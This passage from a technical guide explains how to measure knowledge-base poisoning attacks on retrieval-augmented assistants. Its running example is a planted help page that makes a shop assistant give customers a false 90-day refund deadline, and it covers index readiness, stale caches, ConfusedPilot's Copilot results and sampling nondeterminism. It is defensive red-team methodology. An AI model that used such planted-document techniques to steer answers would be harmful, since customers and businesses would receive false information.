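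Two edits in quick succession can leave the older version in the index, even if nothing crashes. In another of CocoIndex's examples, versions 2 and 3 of a document arrive within a second of each other, but version 2 takes longer to process, so it finishes last and overwrites version 3 without triggering an error. A tester trying several wordings of the planted page could then attribute the old wording's result to the new one.

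Even a normal update may leave an index briefly inconsistent if the database stores vectors separately from metadata, such as a page's version or date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the vector and metadata updates, and a longer one under heavy writing. A gap this short will rarely affect a test. An interrupted update is a greater risk because it can leave the index inconsistent for days.

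### Waits, counts and sequence numbers

The simplest precaution is a fixed pause. On Pinecone's user forum, drainedouticedout reported adding a five-second wait after moving to the serverless version, then in public preview. A staff member replied that the delay depended on the workload and was longer for bulk uploads. A pause long enough for one planted page may therefore be too short after the tester reloads the whole corpus.

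It is better to base the pause on a measured delay, but the measurement can also be wrong. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a memory service that AI agents share. At first, they wrote all the test facts before working through a queue of searches for them, and the median delay was tens of seconds. When they searched for each fact immediately after writing it, each of the eight facts appeared in its first search. The median delay was then 0.83 seconds, roughly the time a search takes. Nearly all of the original delay had come from the queue in their test program.

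Counting documents is no more reliable. The total stays the same if the tester edits a page, or deletes one and adds another, and Qdrant's counts are approximate unless the user asks for an exact one. In *How to check for Data freshness after insertion in pinecone*, a user on the Pinecone forum objects that other systems writing to the same namespace (a partition of an index) also change the count and the sequence number. The objection is right about counts, but sequence numbers are more robust because a higher number still means that the earlier write has taken effect. However, as Pinecone points out, a later write may have altered or deleted the page.

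In *Inaccurate Freshness*, also on Pinecone's forum, a user reports that the sequence number itself was wrong. The user describes uploading large batches, waiting until the query number had caught up, and then searching with a filter that matched only the new vectors. The first few searches returned nothing, but later ones found the vectors, although the number had not changed. Staff suggested that the user's application might be processing requests late and asked for a support ticket. The thread ends there, so the fault could be in Pinecone or in the user's application. Either way, a tester who relied on the number alone would have started too early.

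In *Checking for freshness of the database*, a staff member replying to matthijs endorsed storing the write's number and polling until the index reached it, but said that only direct web requests returned these numbers, not Pinecone's programming libraries. An assistant built on those libraries therefore could not have logged the number for its own searches. The tester would have had to send a separate request, and the number returned would describe that request's results, not the assistant's.

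### A readiness check with a sentinel document

A more direct check is to search for a document whose only purpose is to be found. This sentinel should be harmless and unlike anything else in the corpus, for instance a note on the opening hours of a depot with an invented name. The tester writes it last, after all the changes that the test depends on, and then runs this procedure:

```
streak = 0
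repeat until the deadline:
    search for the sentinel
    search for each deleted document
    if the sentinel appears and no deleted document does:
        streak = streak + 1
    else:
        streak = 0
    if streak = m:
        return "ready"
    pause briefly
return "not ready"
```

The searches must use the same connection, embedding model, filters and consistency level that the assistant uses in the test. The tester looks for the sentinel in the list of retrieved passages, so the generator need not run. If the assistant caches search results, the check must bypass the cache; otherwise, all the hits may come from a single search.

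The sentinel needs unusual wording because a similar document could outrank it. Margalit and colleagues ran 120 searches for facts that should have been visible, and three searches still had not returned the right fact after 30 seconds. They attribute this to ranking, since many of the facts resembled one another. The same problem would make a readiness check fail even though the index was ready.

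One hit is not enough. As a user notes in *Checking if updated documents are visible to search*, a thread on Elastic's forum, the next search may go to a replica that still holds the old version. If the log names the replica, the tester can require several consecutive hits from each. Otherwise, suppose that there are $R$ replicas, that one of them is out of date and that each search goes to a replica at random. The chance that $m$ searches all miss the outdated one is

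$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)^m$$

With three replicas, this probability is 30% after three hits and 0.8% after twelve. The calculation fails if the service always sends the same client to the same replica. In that case, the tester needs to connect as several clients.

Confirming a deletion is harder than confirming an addition because an approximate index can miss a document that is still there, which looks the same as a deletion. Xu and colleagues used exact search in their measurements for this reason. The tester should search for the deleted page using the page's own text and, where the database allows it, repeat the query with exact search.

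Without a deadline, the tester could wait forever, for example on a LanceDB reader that does not check for updates. A "not ready" result describes the system's state, and the tester should find its cause before running any trials. Once the check has passed, the sentinel can stay in the corpus for both the attack runs and the clean baseline, because removing it would be another change to wait for.

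Finding the sentinel does not prove that every other document is searchable. Elasticsearch divides an index into parts called shards, and a user in the Elastic thread found by testing that a dummy document could become visible before all the shards had refreshed. One sentinel per shard would cover that case, but an interrupted update could still leave some of a page's chunks missing.

The tester should therefore also search for the planted page using a sentence from its text. If this search finds the page, then the page is searchable, and its absence from the results for the refund question no longer suggests an unready index. If the search doesn't find it, the tester can use the exact-search control to check whether the page is missing or the approximate index failed to reach it.

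## Caches and old copies that outlive a change

Even when the index is ready, other parts of the system can still be out of date. RAG systems save intermediate results to avoid repeating work and look them up by a key, such as the text of a question. If a change to the corpus neither alters the key nor deletes the saved entry, the system keeps using the old result.

| What the system saves | Usual lookup key | What should invalidate it | What the tester sees if nothing does |
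|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed text and chunks | Document identifier and a hash of its contents | An edit, a deletion or new parsing settings | Searches still return a deleted page |
| Embeddings | Hash of the text, plus the model's name | A new embedding model | Pages rank strangely high or low |
| Search results | The question's text or vector | Any change to the corpus or index | The same passages in every run |
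| Whole answers | The question's text or vector | A change to the evidence, prompt or model | The same reply, word for word |
| Conversation memory | The user, or similarity to the current conversation | Removal of the source behind the memory | The target answer in a new conversation |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any edit to the text changes it.

### Copies made before the search

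According to LlamaIndex's *Ingestion Pipeline + Document Management*, a guide to a toolkit for building RAG systems, the indexing program stores a hash for each document and reprocesses a document only if its hash has changed. Deletions are harder to detect because a deleted file never reaches the program. Of LlamaIndex's three strategies for handling duplicates, only `upserts_and_delete` removes documents that no longer exist at the source. With either of the others, a tester could delete the planted page from the shop's folder, re-run the indexing and still retrieve the page.

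LlamaIndex can also cache the output of each processing step. Its *Advanced Ingestion Pipeline* shows that a repeat run then finishes almost instantly because it reuses the old output. A tester who wants a true rebuild must clear this cache first.

An embedding cache that uses the text's hash as its key cannot return the old vector for an edited page, but it can return an old vector after a change of model. *How to cache embedding results*, from another toolkit, LangChain, warns users to set a separate namespace for each model, because the same text would otherwise have the same key under both. If the shop switches models without setting a new namespace, its unchanged help pages keep their old vectors while a newly planted page gets one from the new model. Scores from two models are not comparable, so the planted page's rank would mean little.

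### A revoked policy that every query still read

In August 2026, Eric, a developer on the Taiwanese site iThome, tested what happens when the source is corrected but the searchable copy is not. The test, described in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"; Eric, 2026), used two versions of a refund policy, an approved one that allowed 30 days and an unreviewed edit that allowed 180. Eric ran five queries in each of four states, with a different random seed for each query.

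| State | Valid version at the source | Version in the searchable corpus | Queries that retrieved the 180-day version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked but stale | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked and rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

Eric had predicted what each query would retrieve, though not what the model would answer, and all 20 predictions were right. The experiment clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but five out of five does not establish a rate. The retriever matched words deterministically and returned one passage, so the seeds affected only the generator, and even five hundred queries would have retrieved the same version.

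Copilot for Microsoft 365, a deployed product that answers employees' questions from their organisation's files, has shown the same effect. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) deleted a file, kept asking the same question and recorded when the reply changed. Copilot went on using a deleted malicious file for about 42 seconds and a deleted benign one for about 164. When they removed the text but kept the file, the times were about 74 and 183 seconds. One reply cited the deleted file with a link that no longer worked.

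RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to periodic indexing and caching. They measured it from Copilot's replies, so they could not tell a cached copy from a delayed deletion inside the index. The figures date from 2024, and Microsoft may have changed the system since.

### Saved searches and saved computation

A cache of search results hides retrieval variation, because twenty runs of the same question may contain only one search. It can also supply old passages, and an answer based on them can be stale even if it is newly written. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argues that a hit in this cache cannot produce a stale answer, because the generator still writes a new one. However, Zeng and Jin (2026), in *FinCacheServe*, a caching system for questions about company filings, found one answer based on old passages among 2,230 requests when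 they cached only search results.

A cache's effect on a test depends on what it stores. FreshCache, a caching system for web search described in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026), saves lists of web addresses separately from the text of the pages. If it reuses a list but fetches the pages again, it gets the current version of an edited page. It misses a page planted after the original search, because that page's address is not on the list.

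A model provider's prompt cache saves the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. Once the planted page is gone from the context, the new prompt differs from the point where the page used to be. The model processes everything after that point afresh, so the cache does not supply the old page. Some RAG systems instead save these calculations separately for each document. Mansoor and colleagues note that such systems rely on the corpus staying the same and do not check whether the saved content is still correct, so a tester should treat them as another place where an old copy can survive.

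### How an attacked answer leaks into a clean run

A semantic cache reuses a stored answer for similar questions as well as identical ones. It stores each question's vector $q'$ with the answer, and returns that answer to a new question $q$ without calling the model if

$$\cos(q, q') \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the similarity threshold. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, give examples from real web searches. "City of baltimore real estate taxes" and "baltimore city real estate tax" have a similarity of 0.981, while "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" have only 0.890. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore reuse the tax answer but not the workout one, although both pairs ask for the same thing.

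Suppose the shop's assistant uses a threshold of 0.90. The similarities below are invented, but plausible.

| Time | Planted page | Question | Similarity to the 10:00 question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | In the corpus | How long do I have to claim a refund? | – | "90 days", newly written and then stored |
| 10:20 | Removed | What is the deadline for claiming a refund? | 0.94 | "90 days", from the cache |
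| 10:21 | Removed | Can I return shoes after five weeks? | 0.71 | "No, the limit is 30 days", newly written |

The 10:20 run is part of the clean baseline, but its answer comes from the attack. The tester might conclude that the model generates "90 days" on its own, or that the page is still in the index.

The error this causes is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the true success rate with the planted page, $b$ the true rate without it, and $c$ the share of baseline runs that receive a stored answer from the attack runs. If those stored answers are typical of the attack runs, the measured baseline is $(1-c)b + ca$, and the measured effect of the page is

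$$a - \big[(1-c)b + ca\big] = (1-c)(a-b)$$

With $a = 60\%$, $b = 0$ and $c = 40\%$, the baseline rises to 24% and the effect shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. Running the baseline first does not help, because clean answers would then leak into the attack runs and shrink the effect by the same factor.

Some caches start to affect results only partway through a test. vCache learns a separate rule for each stored answer, and Cui and colleagues report that it does not reuse an answer until it has checked it against at least four fresh ones. A tester who repeats one question twenty times could see the replies vary at first and then become identical, and mistake this for a change in the model. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache in which a language model approves matches in the background. A wrong approval can affect later runs,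 though not the one that triggered it.

### How often semantic caches are wrong

Cui and colleagues tested fixed thresholds on five streams of queries, with three limits on the share of queries that could receive a wrong cached answer: 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Thresholds of 0.97 and 0.98 each exceeded the limit in six of the fifteen combinations, and 0.99 did so in five. The worst error rate fell from 10.3 times the limit at 0.97 to 8.0 times at 0.98 and 5.2 times at 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 also reduced the share of web searches answered from the cache from 23% to 9%.

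*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proves that if a cache answers a share $h$ of all queries, but only a share $v$ have a valid stored answer, then at least $1 - v/h$ of its hits must be wrong. With $h = 40\%$ and $v = 30\%$, at least a quarter of the hits are wrong. This bound explains some of the more alarming results in other papers. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), for example, every hit by the widely used GPTCache was wrong. The test used 10,000 prompts with similar wording, none of which should have received another's answer, so $v$ was zero and every hit had to be wrong. The result shows that GPTCache returns stored answers to such prompts, but not how often ordinary users send them.

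The same caution applies to *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026). In a test of 200 queries, 146 should not have matched a stored answer, but similarity alone would have accepted all 146. Adding several other checks eliminated these false hits but also rejected 7 of the 54 valid ones.

A stored answer can also be out of date when the question matches exactly. Shah changed numbers in the source documents and repeated earlier questions. On two datasets, a plain semantic cache gave wrong stored answers to 35% and 51.5% of all queries. Some of these errors did not come from the changes, presumably because the small model had got many answers wrong the first time. On the first dataset, 37% of the cache's hits were wrong when the same question was repeated and the documents had not changed, compared with 56% after the edits.

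Shah's own cache reduced the two rates to 0% and 1.5%. It reuses an answer only if the questions are similar, a new search returns much the same passages, the passages common to both searches have the same version, and the new passages contain most of the answer's words. The last check accounted for nearly all of the reduction in Shah's tests, but it could fail in the refund case. By default it ignores words shorter than three characters, so it would skip the "90" in "90 days" and find the remaining words on the 30-day page. The version check would pass too, because the deleted page does not appear in both searches. Only the comparison of passages could catch the error. If the deletion changes one passage in five, the overlap is still 0.67, which may not be low enough to reject the stored answer.

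Expiry times don't reliably prevent stale cached answers on the open web. Mansoor and colleagues found that 14.9% of hits were stale in a cache that combined similarity with an expiry time for each type of question. However, they counted a hit as stale if an underlying page had changed at all, and a language model judged that only about a third of such changes affected the answer.

Zeng and Jin's system deletes stored answers when a source document changes, using an index that links each document to the answers based on it. This step reduced the number of stale outputs from 46 of 208 to none. A newly planted page has no answers linked to it, so this step alone would leave a stored "30 days" answer in place. The system also compares the evidence from the current search with the evidence behind the stored answer, which should detect the new page if the search returns it.

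### Memory of earlier conversations

An assistant that remembers past conversations can repeat a planted claim without retrieving the planted page. In *Day 13｜我沒按過上傳，知識庫卻多了 356 段* ("I never pressed upload, but the knowledge base gained 356 passages"), cyt0809 (2026) examined a personal assistant whose knowledge base was supposed to contain curated notes. All 356 passages were summaries of earlier conversations that the system had saved automatically.

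If one of the tester's conversations includes the reply "90 days", a summary of that conversation could enter the context of a later baseline run. Deleting the planted page would not remove the summary unless the system recorded where the claim came from. People can also create such copies. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who saves a false reply in a new document, which Copilot can retrieve even after the attacker has deleted the original.

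### What an old copy means for the test

A "90 days" reply from an answer cache is not evidence about the model's resistance, because the model did not run. If an old chunk reached the generator, the model ran but was exposed to that chunk, so the run cannot count towards the clean baseline.

The old copy may still be a vulnerability. If the production system has the same caches, customers will receive the false deadline after the shop believes it has removed the page. The harm depends on how long the copy lasts. At 10,000 refund questions a month, or about 330 a day, a cache that keeps answers for 24 hours could misinform hundreds of customers, while a 42-second window would usually pass without a refund question.

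To measure the attack itself, the tester should use separate cache namespaces for the attack runs and the clean baseline, and separate user accounts if the assistant has a memory. The tester can instead bypass the caches, but must disable both reads and writes, because a run that ignores stored answers but saves its own can still contaminate the next one.

Adding the corpus version to every cache key keeps the two conditions separate, as long as the version identifies the corpus that the retriever actually searches. In Eric's stale state, the source had already returned to the 30-day version, so a key based on the source would have labelled the poisoned corpus as clean. A version number also does not prevent other false matches. Zeng and Jin tried 2,376 questions that resembled stored ones, and a semantic cache that checked document versions still accepted 87% of those it should have rejected.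 Many differed from the stored questions in something else, such as the company, the reporting period or the model's settings.

For each run, the tester should log whether each cache had a hit or a miss, along with the matched entry, its similarity score and the time it was stored. Rejected matches should be logged separately. In the defence described in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), the system calls the model once after rejecting a stored answer, so that run contains a fresh generation. Response time is a less reliable sign of a cache hit. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, hits took 408 milliseconds and misses 3,420, but a prompt cache can also make a fresh answer faster.

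Finally, the tester should run one test with every cache on, using a system configured like production but closed to real customers. The tester plants the page, asks the question until the false answer appears, then removes the page and keeps asking, both in the original words and in paraphrases. The time from the page's removal to the last false reply estimates how long customers would remain exposed after a repair, and the tester can use the cache log to identify which copy was responsible.

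## Why the same documents can yield different answers

Suppose the index is ready and every cache is off. The log shows that two runs sent the generator the same five passages in the same order, but the assistant replied "30 days" in one and "90 days" in the other. Retrieval cannot have caused the difference, so this is generation variation. Most of it usually comes from how the software picks the generator's words.

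### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A lower temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software takes the top one.

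Suppose the context contains both the genuine refund page and the planted one, and the reply so far is "You have". At a temperature of 1, the next token is "30" with a probability of 60% and "90" with a probability of 40%. The formula then gives these chances at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Chance of "30" | Chance of "90" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
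| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

An attack success rate therefore holds only for the temperature at which the tester measured it.

### Why replies still vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the calculations that produce a model's text normally include no step that depends on which GPU core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, for example, gives identical results. The common explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time, is therefore mostly wrong.

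The article traces the variation to the other requests on the server:

1. The server processes waiting requests together, as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
2. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a request's sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end.
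3. Adding the numbers in different groups rounds them differently, as it does in an embedding model, so the logits change slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, this small change can put the other one on top.
5. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two replies can diverge from that point.

Sending the server exactly the same set of requests again would reproduce the reply, but a customer cannot do this because they cannot see or control the other requests.

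To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

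In a refund reply that starts "You have 30 days", the model generates the number within the first few tokens. Batch effects can change that number only if the model assigns "30" and "90" nearly equal probabilities at that point, although they may still change the wording of the rest of the reply.

A prompt cache can also alter the arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) processed prompts with and without cached calculations. With the default settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the logits for Llama3.1-8B matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. When a tester repeats a RAG prompt, the first run may therefore use slightly different arithmetic from the rest, though most such differences are too small to change a word.

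### How often the answer changes

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each prompt 50 times, changing the other prompts run alongside it, using Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B on four types of GPU or AI chip. At each step, they tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, for every model and chip.

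The formula for token probabilities explains this pattern. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their logits changes by a small amount $\delta$, the probability $p$ of the first changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

This is $0.24\,\delta$ for a token with a probability of 40% and $0.0099\,\delta$, about 24 times less, for one with a probability of 99%. Batch effects therefore matter most when probability is split between tokens, as is likely when a planted page competes with a genuine one.

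Fu and colleagues expect these shifts to noticeably affect text generated at temperatures above zero. But the effect on a measured success rate will usually be small. If an attack works 40% of the time, chance alone typically moves the result of twenty runs by about 11 percentage points, whereas Fu and colleagues rarely saw shifts as large as 5 points.

At temperature zero, the wording changes much more often than the answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. They used the default settings of SGLang, another serving program.

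| Model | Problems whose text changed with load | Problems whose final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

A tester who compared whole replies would greatly overestimate how often the refund period changes. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer may be less stable. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a small rounding difference early in the reasoning can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

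*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports rates of variation at temperature zero of 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. These rates are the number of distinct replies divided by the number of runs, not the share of calls that differ. In thirty runs, 0.24 means about seven distinct replies, which could be evenly split or could consist of one reply given 24 times and six others given once each. A perfectly repeatable model would score 1/30, or about 0.03. It is unclear why llama3.1-8b varied at all, because Nicholson ran it locally with one request at a time and fixed seeds. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply from either model was distinct.

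### Deterministic serving in 2026

Testers who run an open-weight generator themselves can now remove much of the batch effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the Thinking Machines work. vLLM has a similar mode, but its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta feature that the operator must switch on. With a fixed seed, the mode also makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero.

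These modes work better for some models than for others. Qin and colleagues tested each program's mode with two versions of the attention calculation, for four combinations in all, while varying the batch, the division of the prompt and the reuse of saved calculations. Three of the combinations gave identical logits in every comparison when running Llama3.1-8B, but all four gave some mismatches in every category when running Gemma3-4B. vLLM's list of tested models includes the Llama 3.1 series but no Gemma 3 model, so the tester should check the list before relying on its mode.

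Deterministic modes also make serving slower. Xin and colleagues found that they took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system, Detent. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced a server's token throughput by up to 74%. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed a deterministic reply forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is mostly confined to debugging and verification.

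Hosted services do not normally guarantee repeatable replies. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

A deterministic mode is most useful for reproducing one odd reply exactly, so that the tester can change one passage and see how the reply changes. Repeating that reply a hundred times doesn't show how often customers would get it.

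### What temperature zero hides

Testers often choose temperature zero because the results look consistent. Suppose the shop's assistant runs at a temperature of 1 in production, where "90" has a 40% chance and "30" a 60% chance. A tester using temperature zero would see "30" every time and report that the attack failed, but four in ten customers who ask would get the wrong deadline.

The same 40% chance can also produce a success in every test. If "30" has only a 35% chance and "14" has the other 25%, "90" is the most likely token, and the model produces it every time at temperature zero. The tester then reports that the attack always works, although most customers would not see the target answer. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, the result may depend on how busy the server is.

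Testing more questions does not remove the problem. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning by Miller, in whose true/false example lowering the temperature from 1 to zero raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. These figures would result, for example, if the questions' chances of success at temperature 1 were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, which gives an average of 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions whose chance was above 1/2 and always fails on the rest. Three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1 lies above 1/2, so the expected score rises to 3/4.

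The temperature setting may also have no effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat an economics exam, OpenAI's own service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. In the study, DeepSeek's R1 received the same prompt twice with the temperature set to zero and reached the same correct result through two different derivations. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, also silently ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. If a tester believes that such a model is running at temperature zero, the test itself has a state fault.

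Runs at the production temperature, which may be zero, give the success rate that customers face. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can also read the 40% from a single run. Fu and colleagues propose this to estimate how sensitive a reply is without generating it again. It works less well for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of "90" then depends on the reasoning in that run.

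### Silent changes to a hosted model

A provider can change a model's weights, number format or hidden instructions without changing its name. Fu and colleagues mention research on detecting such changes by comparing a service's replies over repeated queries. New hardware alone can also change the replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs can change replies significantly, even when the software always picks the most likely token.

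One changed reply does not show that the provider changed anything, since sampling or a different batch could also explain it. The tester needs to freeze the context and compare how often the reply appears over repeated runs. Suppose a saved prompt containing the planted page produced "90 days" in 12 of 20 runs last week and does so in 3 of 20 today, with the same settings. If the rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Because the search did not run, any real change must be in the generator or the service around it.

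If the frozen context still gives about 12 in 20 but end-to-end runs have dropped to 3 in 20, the tester should look at the search, the index and the caches. The saved prompts should include some for which the model's answer varies between runs, because a small change in the model will barely alter the results of a prompt that gets the same answer 99% of the time.

### Passage order, number and distractors

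When the context changes between runs, the effect on the answer depends on the number of passages and the model, as well as on whether the planted page is included. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) gave several models between 1 and 50 retrieved passages. On questions about Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 and Google's FLAN models did best with ten or more and then levelled off. The Llama 2 and 3 models and Claude Haiku peaked below five passages and then declined. On one dataset, the Llama and Claude models could do worse with passages than with none, even when one of the passages contained the right answer.

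These models are now old, and current ones may cope better with irrelevant text. The 2025 version of *RAGGED* concludes that this ability has the most influence on a RAG system's stability, and that changing the retriever, reranker or prompt does not fundamentally alter the pattern. The tester should therefore repeat the trials when the shop replaces its generator, even if the search still returns the same pages.

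More complete retrieval can coincide with worse answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) ran one RAG system 56 times on the same 500 questions with different settings.

| Passages retrieved | Questions for which the search found the right source | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 |
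| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 |

Muthyam suggests that extra passages distract or overload the generator, but truncated prompts may be a simpler explanation for some of the decline. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model, and the software cut off prompts at 512 tokens. With five passages, the average prompt was 470 tokens long. The question came after the passages, so the cut may have removed it in some runs.

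Twelve of the 56 runs measured stability. The generator always took the most likely token, and the random seed only decided which retrieved passages the program replaced with random ones. The average F1 varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, but each average covered 500 questions, so individual answers could have changed much more.

Irrelevant passages do not always make answers less accurate. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Llama2-7b answered 19% of questions correctly with five retrieved passages, and 25% after the researchers added ten random Wikipedia documents. The extra pages in a help centre's search results are more likely to cover related topics, such as the deadline for exchanges, and could distract the model more than random ones.

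"Lost in the Middle", which Muthyam cites, also found that models can fail to use relevant information depending on where it appears in a long context. A change in the order of the same five pages therefore counts as retrieval variation.

The tester can measure the effect of position by putting the planted page in each of the five places, with the other four pages in a fixed order. Twenty runs for each place takes 100 calls. If the success rate is about the same in every place, small changes of rank within the context have little effect. If the rate is 60% in first place and 10% in third, those changes could explain much of the variation in end-to-end runs.

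### When a model controls the search

Retrieval and generation variation are harder to separate when a language model takes part in the search. Many assistants have a model rewrite the customer's question before searching. "How long do I have to claim a refund?" might become "refund deadline" in one run and "refund policy time limit" in the next. If the planted page ranks fourth for the first query and seventh for the second, and the retrieval cutoff falls between those ranks, the page reaches the answering model only in the first run. This is retrieval variation because the contexts differ, but it comes from the random choice of words in the rewriting step, so it can occur even when the index is perfectly repeatable.

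A language model that reranks the passages can have a similar effect, because sampling or a change in the batch may reverse the order of two close candidates at the cutoff. An agent that decides what to search for next can introduce more variation at every step, because each query depends on earlier results and on what the model wrote about them. Gupta's runs, for example, varied in their number of searches.

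*QUIVER* (2026), a framework for systems made of several AI components, distinguishes noise origins, which can produce different outputs from identical inputs, from propagators, whose outputs vary only because their inputs do. A tester can apply this distinction to ordinary logs by comparing only the runs in which a component received the same input. Suppose the system rewrote the question as "refund deadline" in 12 of 20 runs. If the search returned the same list in all 12, there is no sign that the index adds variation of its own, and the rewriting step is the one to investigate. If the lists differ, the search is a noise origin too.

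### Replaying queries and results

Replay tests the same thing more directly. The tester saves each step's output and reuses it in later runs instead of running the step again.

| What the tester replays | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Nothing (an end-to-end run) | Rewriting, search, reranking and answer |
| The rewritten query | Search, reranking and answer |
| The search results | Reranking and answer |
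| The final context | Answer only |

Suppose 70% of runs use the query "refund deadline", which always brings the planted page into the context, and the other 30% use a query that never does. The generator gives the target answer half the time when the page is in the context and never when it isn't. End-to-end runs therefore succeed 35% of the time. Replaying "refund deadline" raises the rate to 50%, and replaying the other query lowers it to zero. Freezing a context that contains the page also gives 50%, so the search and the reranker add no variation, and the variation outside the generator comes from query rewriting.

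For an agent, the tester has to log every search in order, with the exact query, filters and results. During a replay, a program returns the saved results for any query in the log. If the agent writes a query that is not in the log, it is safer to stop and record where this happened than to return the results of the most similar saved query, which would repeat the error of a semantic cache. The tester can also replay the first two searches and let the agent continue freely twenty times, then replay the first three and let it continue another twenty times. If the replies vary much less after the third search than after the second, the third step is an important source of the variation.

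Retrieval variation can only be partly separated from generation variation, because the planted page can influence later searches. If an agent reads the page in its first search and then searches for "90-day refund form", the second query is part of the attack's effect. Replaying a second query from a clean run would remove that effect and could make the attack look weaker than it is.

A fixed corpus avoids the problem of missing log entries. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for agents that answer difficult research questions, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every run searches the same documents whatever queries the agent sends. Researchers can therefore change the retriever and keep the agent, or the reverse, without changes to the web affecting the results. The agent's queries still vary between runs, so repeated runs remain necessary.

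A tester can do the same for the shop with two fixed copies of its help pages, one with the planted page and one without. Tests on these copies cannot detect a stale cache or a late index update in the live system.

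## Recording the configuration and the corpus version

Comparing two copies of the help pages is fair only if the systems that search them are identical apart from the planted page. To check this, the tester needs to record the corpus version, which identifies a fixed state of the document collection, and a configuration snapshot, which lists every setting and component version that can change a run. Both go in a file called a manifest, which the tester can use later to check whether the system has changed.

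Selbie and Pakeman, in *Optimizing RAG retrieval*, advise changing only one variable between test runs. In a security test, that variable is usually the planted document, and everything in this table should stay fixed:

| What to record | How a change could affect the refund test |
|---|---|
| Name and hash of every document | Someone may edit a page without renaming it |
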